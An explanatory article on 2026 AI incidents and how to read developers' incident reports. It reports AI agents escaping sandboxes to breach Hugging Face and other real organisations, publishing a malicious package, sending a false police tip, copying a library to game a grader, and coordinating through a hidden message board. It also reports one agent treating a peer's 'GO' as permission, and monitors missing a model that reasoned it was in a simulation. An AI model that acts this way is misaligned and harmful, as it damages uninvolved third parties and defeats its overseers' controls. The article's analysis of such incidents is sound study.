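# Who judges AI model failures, and how developers' incident reports are produced

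## What an AI incident is, and what has to be judged about it

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models, test them and release them to customers. At any of these stages, a model can do something its developer did not intend, and in 2026 several such events damaged organisations that had no part in the work. The developer usually has the fullest record of what the model did, so it normally investigates the event, publishes an account of it (an incident report) and decides what kind of failure it was. Whether other people should accept that account depends on exactly what the developer has decided, and several different decisions are often grouped under the word "incident".

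### Basic terms

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The transcript of an agent run contains the instructions, the actions, the tools' output and, if the developer keeps it, the model's reasoning. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes before it acts or answers. It is useful evidence of why a model did something, but it leaves out some of what influences the model's behavior.

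In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI gives an example from its own training runs, in which it asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the setup, reached the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the copy, so training reinforced the behaviour.

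A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a developer can run a model without exposing other systems or the internet to it. Many tests of hacking skill take place in a sandbox. These are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Developers commonly switch off some safeguards for these tests, such as the classifiers that block dangerous requests in the released product, to measure the model's full capabilities.

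### The main cases

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their sandbox through a flaw in an internal software service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They expected to find material there that would help them solve the tasks. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 700 agents had acted together (CNA, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*).

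OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own test transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. On 9 September, the company disclosed a fourth case, from January, in a longer assessment of the models' behaviour. In all four cases, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

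The four differ a good deal in what the models did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it recognised that the target was real.
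- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

### Where an incident begins and ends

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or crossed a limit that its developer or operator had set. Either half is enough. Official bodies have tended to build on one half or the other. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an entry in that intergovernmental organisation's monitor of AI events, classes the Anthropic cases as an "AI Incident" on the ground that the harm was real and not merely potential. (Software generated both the label and the reasoning, and the OECD does not present them as its official view.)

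In October, three US agencies adopted a definition of a "control incident" that does not depend on harm. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure from attack. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), their voluntary guide, defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures by which an operator defines the task or maintains human oversight. Statutes that require companies to report incidents use their own definitions.

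The definition should include both harm and broken limits. A definition based only on harm would leave out an agent that escapes but breaks nothing, which is an event a developer would want to learn from. If only broken limits counted, a developer that set few limits would have few incidents to report.

Incidents differ from four related kinds of event. The first is the near miss, an event that could have become a harmful incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies' definition covers events that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. On 8 May, for instance, an OpenAI agent with no internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. It tried to trick the internal package service, Artifactory, into fetching them, but failed. Eighteen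 days later, other agents used a flaw of the same type in the same service and got through.

A failure provoked in a test is not an incident unless its effects reach outside the test. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The model crossed a stated limit in each of those runs, but the limit was part of the experiment and the victims were simulated. Such results measure propensity, which is how readily a model behaves in a given way.

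Deliberate misuse by a person is excluded by the word "uninstructed". NIST, NSA and CISA apply it to actions that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent reads and obeys them (a prompt injection), the agent counts as instructed, and the primary cause lies with the attacker. Not everyone sorts events this way: NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) puts harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions together, on the other side of a line from attacks that target AI systems. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.)

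The remaining category is the ordinary software fault, in which the model's choice of actions plays no part. The distinction is clear in principle but can be hard to draw during an incident. Late on 4 July, OpenAI's Artifactory service became unavailable, which could have been an ordinary fault. Responders then found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins capable of running commands. Agents had taken administrator control of the service, and their heavy traffic had brought it down.

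### Three hard cases

**Harm during a test with the safeguards off.** OpenAI says the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran without the protections of its commercial products. It reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software of the production version of ChatGPT, though it calls some of these experiments preliminary. This matters for judging how likely the behaviour is among customers, but not for judging whether an incident took place. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test.

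A case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August is a little harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, again without cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The event still qualifies as an incident because the model exceeded its authority, even though it was allowed to be online.

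**A forbidden action that harmed nobody.** From 9 July, an OpenAI agent worked to replace a trusted software image in Artifactory's store with one it controlled. Any test machine that later loaded the image would have run the agent's code. The agent succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the replacement. If an incident requires realised harm, this was at most a hazard. Under the definition above, it is an incident because the agent had already defeated a control. It is also a near miss with respect to harm, but calling it only a near miss understates what happened.

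**A harmful action that the instructions seemed to allow.** Anthropic prompted the models to capture the flag but did not state which systems were in scope. When Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, it attacked a real company with the same name. Its instructions did not explicitly forbid this. In July, Anthropic gave that fact considerable weight, arguing that a capture-the-flag scenario is by design an instruction to attack an external system. By September, it called the attack reckless because the model had recognised that the company was real and had almost never questioned whether it had permission.

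How the US agencies' definition applies here depends on what the instruction meant. The agent did as its operator directed if it was told to attack whatever it could reach, but it went beyond its task and breached an implicit but obvious limit if it was told to attack the target built for it. The second reading seems better, because Anthropic had also told the model that everything was a simulation, which makes no sense as permission to attack a real business. The classification is the same under either reading, because harm alone is sufficient, and the four runs extracted credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of production data.

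### Why the number of incidents varies so much

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources and covers a very wide range of events, described as steps by a model that "outside evaluators would consider problematic". These include events in internal tests and real-world use, successful and unsuccessful attempts to get past guardrails, and some work akin to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused real-world harm.

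A total of this size does not require a high rate of failure. Mills's sources said that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. As a purely hypothetical example, if 5% of 400,000 runs contained something odd, there would be 20,000 cases. The rate also depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain runs, but these were adversarial experiments in which the task could not be solved any other way. A count of provoked failures would include those runs, but a count of incidents would not.

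A total is of little use unless readers know the rule used to produce it. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and reported no cases as severe as the four it already knew about. OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out what the company will disclose. The totals of four, six and tens of thousands are compatible because they count different things, and the developers chose the thresholds for the two smaller ones.

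### Five judgements

Once an event counts as an incident, someone still has to judge five things: what happened, why the model did it, what type of failure it was, how serious it was, and who is answerable. Reports often don't separate these judgments. The Mythos 5 case helps distinguish them because Anthropic changed its mind about only some of them.

Logs and timestamps show what happened. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One of them was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. These facts did not change between July and September.

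Anthropic did change its explanation of why the incident happened. In July it wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its chain of thought. After further experiments, the company concluded that Claude had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. The company also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

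Anthropic's July judgment about the type of failure depended on that explanation. If the model was honestly mistaken, the fault lay mainly with the people who had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the model to behave as its developer intends. (The harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools.) By the end of August the company was citing both an operational failure and problems in the models themselves. Its September assessment concentrates on the problems in the models, though it treats them as severe instances of known problems, not as a new kind.

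An incident can be serious because of the damage it did or because of what it suggests about the model. In the July report, Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 attack had the most serious impact because of the data the model reached. In the September report, it was most concerned about Mythos 5 because of what the transcript suggested about the model. A single severity score doesn't show when an incident did little damage but is still a serious warning about the model.

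Who is answerable does not follow from any of the other four. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That commitment concerns repairs and does not determine what either company owes the organisations whose systems the models entered.

The same person will rarely be equipped to judge all five. Hugging Face's staff discovered the intrusion into their systems and disclosed it on 16 July, and they were well placed to establish which credentials the intruder had taken and how much damage it had done. They did not have the agents' transcripts, so they could not tell why the agents had broken in. OpenAI had the transcripts but for some days did not know they were relevant to the breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to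 ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It became clear that both companies were probably investigating the same event only on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

Elected officials have a similar difficulty judging whether a developer's safeguards would have worked. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, can publicly press a developer on who should answer for an incident. But when Anthropic assured him that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, he replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" as long as the company withheld the logs.

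## How a developer produces an incident report, and how to read one

The logs that Anthropic withheld from Casar are the raw material of an incident report. The developer decides what to monitor, which old transcripts to search, where to begin the account and how to explain the model's behaviour. It also decides which outsiders to involve, what to remove on legal or security grounds, when to publish and how to handle corrections. Any of these choices can change what a reader concludes, even if every sentence in the report is true.

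OpenAI's 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August 2026, shows most of these choices. Anthropic's reports from the same summer are more useful for understanding the search for earlier incidents, because the company found and described a mistake in its own search.

### Detection

A developer decides what its monitoring tools look for, which alerts reach a person and whether that person may stop a run. The detection date a company reports is the date on which this system finally worked. Readers will find it more useful to look for earlier dates on which somebody saw part of the problem and carried on, and OpenAI's report contains several.

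The table of events at the back starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory, the internal package service. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board where agents traded requests and, later, methods of attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

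On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic check of which network services accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. This was a clear chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach two weeks later, but the report covers it in only three sentences. OpenAI does not explain what the staff understood about the agents' communication, what rule they applied or whether anyone senior heard about it. The company says it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, so the technical report leaves out much of the human response.

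When Artifactory crashed on 4 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine underneath their test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described both the June decision and the stolen secrets on the day the report appeared.

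In the first public notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the alert of 19 July. But Hugging Face had announced the breach three days before that alert, as the notice acknowledges, so the phrase can't mean that OpenAI discovered the breach first. When a developer says it detected something, it helps to ask exactly what it detected and whether someone else had already found it.

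### Searching past runs

Once a developer knows about one incident, it has to decide which transcripts to search for others, how to search them, and how bad a case must be to go into the report.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the following day. It reported reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which a model works through the records. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the set it had missed.

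"We found three" means there were at least three incidents. It can mean there were only three if the search covered every run that might contain an incident and would have recognised any it saw. This search did not meet the first condition. It did not examine the transcripts in the missed set, so it could not have found any incidents there.

The gap also makes any rate calculated from the July figures unreliable. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Counting affected runs instead gives about one in 23,500, since one of the incidents consisted of four runs. But the missed transcripts are absent from both the incident count and the run total, so nobody could tell from the July report whether the true rate was higher or lower. The fourth incident also moved the date of the earliest known case from April back to January, and it involved an older model.

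The wider search that followed covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). An initial scan looked for traces such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, then went to Claude. The search found the same four incidents again and, according to Anthropic, no others "of similar or worse severity".

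This greatly improved the coverage, but the search's sensitivity is harder to judge. It found all four known cases again, which is reassuring but a small test. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. The search would also have missed any incident that left none of the traces the initial scan looked for, because that incident would have been among the 98% of transcripts that Claude never reviewed.

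Wording about severity also matters, because a statement that rules out other incidents of similar severity leaves room for less severe ones. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on outside systems, which it had discovered in late September. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Anthropic considers these cases less severe than some of its earlier incidents, so the September statement may still be correct, but anyone who took it to mean there was nothing else to report was wrong. OpenAI used similar wording on 28 July, when it said it had found no other activity at the same "level of severity or scale" as the Hugging Face breach. The same update mentioned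 a few outside accounts that models had accessed during other evaluations.

A finding can also be limited by where the developer looked. On 31 August, Anthropic reported the results of running automated monitors over recent tests of pre-release models. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. These results don't extend to evaluations run outside that tooling.

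News coverage tends to omit these distinctions. Anthropic found three of the incidents in the July search and one in the set that search had missed. The search of 481 million transcripts found no new case that serious, but The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, makes it sound as if that search turned up all the incidents.

### Reconstructing the events

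Investigators next have to turn logs into a sequence of events. They choose where it begins, which events belong to it and how much detail to give. OpenAI's narrative starts on 8 May, though its table begins on 20 April. OpenAI also treats the agents' attack on its own infrastructure as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and says it included the attack on its infrastructure for completeness and because that attack triggered the alert.

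Where the developer draws that boundary affects what its statements mean. On 28 July, OpenAI said that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report added that on 19 July, agents running on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had used key material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI says that this model is distinct from Astra, had different later training, and was not intended for release. The two statements are consistent, but someone who had read only the July update would not have known that any model from Astra's family had attacked anything.

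The reconstruction is strongest where separate organisations' records match. Hugging Face's investigators had seen OpenAI's Artifactory hostname in their own evidence, and the outside storage account that OpenAI had found its agents using. JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the software flaws. By contrast, OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence that any machine ran a poisoned software image rests entirely on its own logs and on how thoroughly it searched them.

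### Observation, inference, characterisation and promise

The explanation is the part of a report in which facts and judgements are most likely to share a sentence. It helps to sort the sentences into four kinds. An observation records something that the developer saw or measured. An inference goes from observations to a cause or a motive. A characterisation tells readers how to regard the event, and a promise concerns what the developer will do. These examples, in paraphrase except for the quoted words, come from OpenAI's report:

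| Kind | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set that no model had ever solved. | The message-board records and the list of unsolved tasks |
| Inference | Difficult tasks were a significant factor in leading models to probe their sandbox. | Experiments that vary the difficulty and keep the working time fixed |
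| Characterisation | The incident was an "outlier scenario". | Figures on how often the same conditions occur |
| Promise | OpenAI will define which behaviours staff must escalate. | The finished rules, and evidence that staff follow them |

The unsolved set contained 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. This supports the inference but doesn't quite establish it, because OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and agents stuck on impossible tasks presumably work longer. Difficulty could matter in itself, or mainly because it gives an agent more time to find the board.

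OpenAI's characterisation of the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" is less convincing. It lists impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But according to its own report, two training tasks became impossible by accident within a single week in May, and OpenAI trained the main model to be persistent. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during one of the training runs behind that model. All three conditions had causes that would continue unless OpenAI changed something.

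Readers of an incident report can easily mistake promises for completed work. Under the repeated heading "Changes made", OpenAI lists both measures it has put in place and measures it "is developing", such as tools for halting evaluations across the whole company. The verbs are a better guide to what is finished than the heading. For instance, OpenAI has expanded the monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and evaluations, but covering every workload in which a model has tools is still a "goal". OpenAI gives no completion dates for most of the unfinished items, so later readers will have trouble showing that those items are overdue.

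A developer's inference about why its model misbehaved sometimes differs between documents. In the technical report, OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, and gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of stealing a solution. According to OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had the correct flag by cheating. They had read public code for the test and believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because of that belief, but OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the continued attacks did not raise their scores. METR and Redwood reached a similar view of the motive in their separate investigation. Someone who reads only the technical report therefore gets a simpler explanation than the one OpenAI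 had when it published the report.

### Outside checking

OpenAI says that it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings". A later passage describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning OpenAI's lawyers. CrowdStrike was therefore working for OpenAI's side, though its check may still have been independent to some extent. Companies in the United States often hire forensic firms through their lawyers after a breach, partly because it can help them keep the firm's work confidential if somebody sues. The arrangement doesn't suggest that CrowdStrike's work was poor.

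OpenAI also does not say which findings CrowdStrike validated, which records it saw or whether it disagreed with anything. The word "validate" could mean anything from repeating the whole investigation to reading a draft. METR and Redwood, by contrast, published their own findings, although OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

A narrow confirmation can be more useful than a broad endorsement. After the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation were not compromised. Readers know exactly what Modal confirmed, and Modal was in a position to know, though it also had a commercial interest in the answer.

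For its July review, Anthropic worked with Irregular, which had built the misconfigured exercises. Irregular had technical knowledge that Anthropic needed, but it also had a stake in how the report divided the blame. Readers of any outside check should find out who chose its scope, who paid for it, and whether the outsider could publish a disagreement.

### What legal and security review removes

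Some omissions from incident reports protect people. Publishing a working attack before the vendor has fixed the flaw would help criminals, and a victim may not want its name in the news. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts in July to protect the affected organisations. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that in October the company left out the names of outside entities at the request of some of them.

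Developers also face legal risk, because an admission in a public report could be used against them later. In the week of OpenAI's technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the incident, and Axios reported that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. The technical report, published on 26 August, says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's blog post of the same day says they "should have". Only the blog post's wording concedes that the company ought to have responded earlier. OpenAI does not explain the difference, which might just be loose editing. Readers should still compare such passages, since the milder wording appeared in the longer and more formal document.

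Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI also had not published the prompt it gave the agents and did not respond when she asked about it. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use as they are or change. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell what limits the agents were given, and the classification of an incident can depend heavily on those limits, as the previous section showed. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's post-mortem, which includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report has no code excerpts, and it illustrates the agents' communication with a hypothetical message, although OpenAI staff had shown real messages at the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier.

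Other critics objected that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. A paraphrase can hide whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule. In the report, OpenAI writes that messages from other agents caused models "to deviate from their goal". The blog post quotes an agent that had written, before attacking Hugging Face, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted the word "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The report's paraphrase leaves out that the first agent recognised the limit and then accepted permission from a peer that had no power to give it.

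Even the blog post gives only a selection of short excerpts, some with gaps. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to join in and agents that took part, but it does not say how many did either. The excerpts show that certain kinds of reasoning occurred, but a reader would need the transcripts, or a count by someone who had read them, to learn how common each kind was.

Some of the missing material does not belong in an incident report. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), experts at the security firm IANS say that OpenAI left open what standards and governance the industry should adopt. That is a fair question, but a developer can give a full account of its own failure without answering it. The missing explanation of the 27 June decision is a more serious gap, because only OpenAI can fill it.

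### Would production safeguards have caught it?

Both developers said that the protections on their commercial products would have caught the behaviour. Customers naturally want to know this, but the claim is about something that did not happen, so its reliability depends on how the developer tested it. OpenAI's version combines several claims of different strength.

Its cybersecurity classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is unsurprising, because the test requires working attacks, which the classifiers exist to block. They would presumably also have flagged an agent that stayed in its sandbox and solved the task honestly. The result suggests that an ordinary customer would have trouble running such a test, but it is little evidence of whether the classifiers can recognise an agent that is escaping.

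The hundredfold fall in the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, mentioned in the previous section, is harder to interpret. One passage of the technical report attributes it to the ChatGPT version of the instructions and software, while a later one refers to Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Neither gives the starting rate. If half of the runs had gone wrong at first, for example, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 200, which would still mean a lot of incidents for a product with many users. The phrase "can drop" suggests that this was a good result among several, and OpenAI does not report the range.

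OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex mode in which another model checks actions that need extra permissions. It applied auto-review to runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested. This replay also can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. During the incident, the agents were blocked several times and responded by looking for ways around the blocks.

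OpenAI's most specific claim is that the system it had deployed by late August to monitor models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident, but did not run them on these evaluations. During the investigation, it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident, so the improved system would naturally do well on this case. Staff also have to act on an alert. On 27 June, a tool alerted OpenAI's staff, who found the message board but let the run continue. The new rule that responders should pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes may therefore matter more than the better monitor.

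Anthropic's September assessment shows how to make such a claim more useful. In July, the company had said only that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. It later tested several safeguards separately on the three main incidents. The cyber classifiers of one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. New monitors that read the chain of thought after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

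A customer can use a list like this, including the failures it reports. But the developer was testing its own products on cases it already knew about. A stronger test would run the safeguards, exactly as they stood before the incident, on both harmless and harmful transcripts, and report the misses and false alarms.

### When developers disclose, and what prompts them

Disclosure delays are easier to judge if you separate how long the developer took to find the event, to tell the people affected, and to tell the public. All dates below are from 2026.

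| Event | Happened | Developer found it | Told those affected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three incidents (Anthropic) | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Week of 9 October | 9 October |

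In most of these cases, the longest delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic published six days after identifying its three incidents, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected the intrusion either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

Something outside normal monitoring usually brought the events to light. Hugging Face's announcement made the first case public before OpenAI knew of its part in it. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, and preparations for METR's investigation revealed the gap in that search. This suggests that a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that a developer has had none, especially if nothing has yet given it a reason to look.

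The police tip shows why the delay matters even when there is little technical damage. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a public website to send Philadelphia's police a tip about an unsolved homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. Its instructions had told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic attributed the submission to an automated testing process, which it had since stopped. The police learned of it nearly twelve weeks later and called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident to the city" unacceptable, The Business Times reported. Anthropic said that the cases it had found in these categories had minimal real-world impact. That may be right, but the police were better placed to judge whether a false tip about a murder could do harm, and they could not do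 so until they knew about it.

Developers give several reasons for waiting to publish details. In July, OpenAI said that it was sharing preliminary findings and would give more detail once it finished its investigation. The technical report followed 36 days after the first notice. Both companies contacted affected organisations before publishing, and OpenAI reported software flaws to the vendor so that it could fix them. These are good reasons to hold back some details for a while, but none of them justifies a delay in telling an affected organisation once the developer has identified it.

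A report published quickly can also be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic attributes both the incomplete search and the limits of its first analysis to its wish to disclose promptly, and it later withdrew a claim about what its models had believed. It would have done better to publish the established facts just as fast and leave the explanation open. In July it was already known that 15 systems had run Mythos 5's package, but working out why the model had published it took weeks of experiments.

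### Corrections and later versions

An early report will contain mistakes, so its quality depends partly on how the developer corrects them. On 21 July, OpenAI described one of the models involved as an "even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added a dated update saying that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and left the original wording in place below. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction like this is not a failure of public reporting, as a silent change would be, because it preserves what the company knew at the time.

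OpenAI's notice contains a small example of an undated change. On 5 August, the page opened with a statement that OpenAI was conducting a review with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee and would publish a technical report "in the coming weeks". OpenAI later replaced that paragraph with a link to the findings. The change did no harm because OpenAI had published the report as promised. But if it hadn't, a reader would have needed an old copy of the page to show that OpenAI had promised one.

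A correction can also be hard to find because it is in another document. Anthropic added a dated note to its July report on 3 August to correct the name of the evaluation in OpenAI's incident. But it announced a much bigger change, to its explanation of its own models' behaviour, in the separate assessment of 9 September. Anyone quoting a first report should check for later ones from the same developer.

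### Reports on released products

Incident reports read differently when the public has already seen the failure. Two from 2025 concern products that people were using every day.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users noticed almost immediately, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, describes the decision to launch. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called "the wrong call". It said the likely cause was a combination of training changes, including a new reward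 signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traced complaints that Claude's answers had become worse to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different type of use, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third made the software that selects each next word drop likely candidates. Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of heavy demand. It admitted that its own evaluations had missed the decline users were describing, and that its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations, had made the problem harder to investigate.

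The GPT-4o update changed the model itself, while Anthropic's bugs were in the systems that served its models. So only OpenAI's report had to explain why people had approved a model despite a warning, and it did this better than the company's 2026 report explains the decision of 27 June. Anthropic's report could give more technical detail, partly because the bugs involved no victim's secrets and no attack that others could copy.

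In both cases, users also had their own saved conversations and could check whether the dates and symptoms in the report matched what they had seen. They could not check the causes because they had no access to the training signals or the server configurations. In the 2026 incidents, Hugging Face could make a similar comparison using its own logs, but the public had no record of the tests and had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

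## What evidence shows why a model acted as it did

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic dropped its first explanation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, which was that the model had believed the real internet was a simulation. By then it had used seven kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead in a different way: the models' actions, their chains of thought, their answers to follow-up questions, re-runs with edited evidence, readings of their internal activations, a rebuilt version of the scenario, and training data.

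### From "it said so" to "that is why"

Written out as an argument, the July explanation of Mythos 5 has four steps:

1. The model wrote, many times, that it was in a simulation.
2. What it wrote was a true report of what it believed.
3. The belief made the difference. If the model had thought the systems were real, it would have left them alone.
4. The belief was a reasonable one, given the evidence the model had.

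Steps 1 to 3 lead from "the model said it believed P" to "it acted because it believed P". Anthropic also needed step 4 before it could treat the incidents as mainly operational failures. In July it wrote that the misconfiguration had led the models to their belief "arguably reasonably".

A transcript can establish only step 1. Step 2 fails if the model's written justification did not match its internal state. Step 3 fails if the model sincerely believed the internet was a simulation but would have attacked anyway. Step 4 fails if the model believed something and acted on it, but reached that belief by explaining away all the evidence against it.

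People disagree about whether "belief" is the right word for a language model, and Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes differed over what it means for a model to hold one. Here it is enough to define a belief as a state that changes when the evidence changes and that affects what the model does. Investigators can test for both properties.

### Actions

The record of Mythos 5's run goes up to action 1,881. According to Anthropic, the model reached the real internet at about action 30, using credentials it had found inside the exercise, and had settled on the malicious package by action 69. It then spent most of the run trying to get an account on PyPI. It needed an email address for the account and a phone number for the email address, so it tried credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number.

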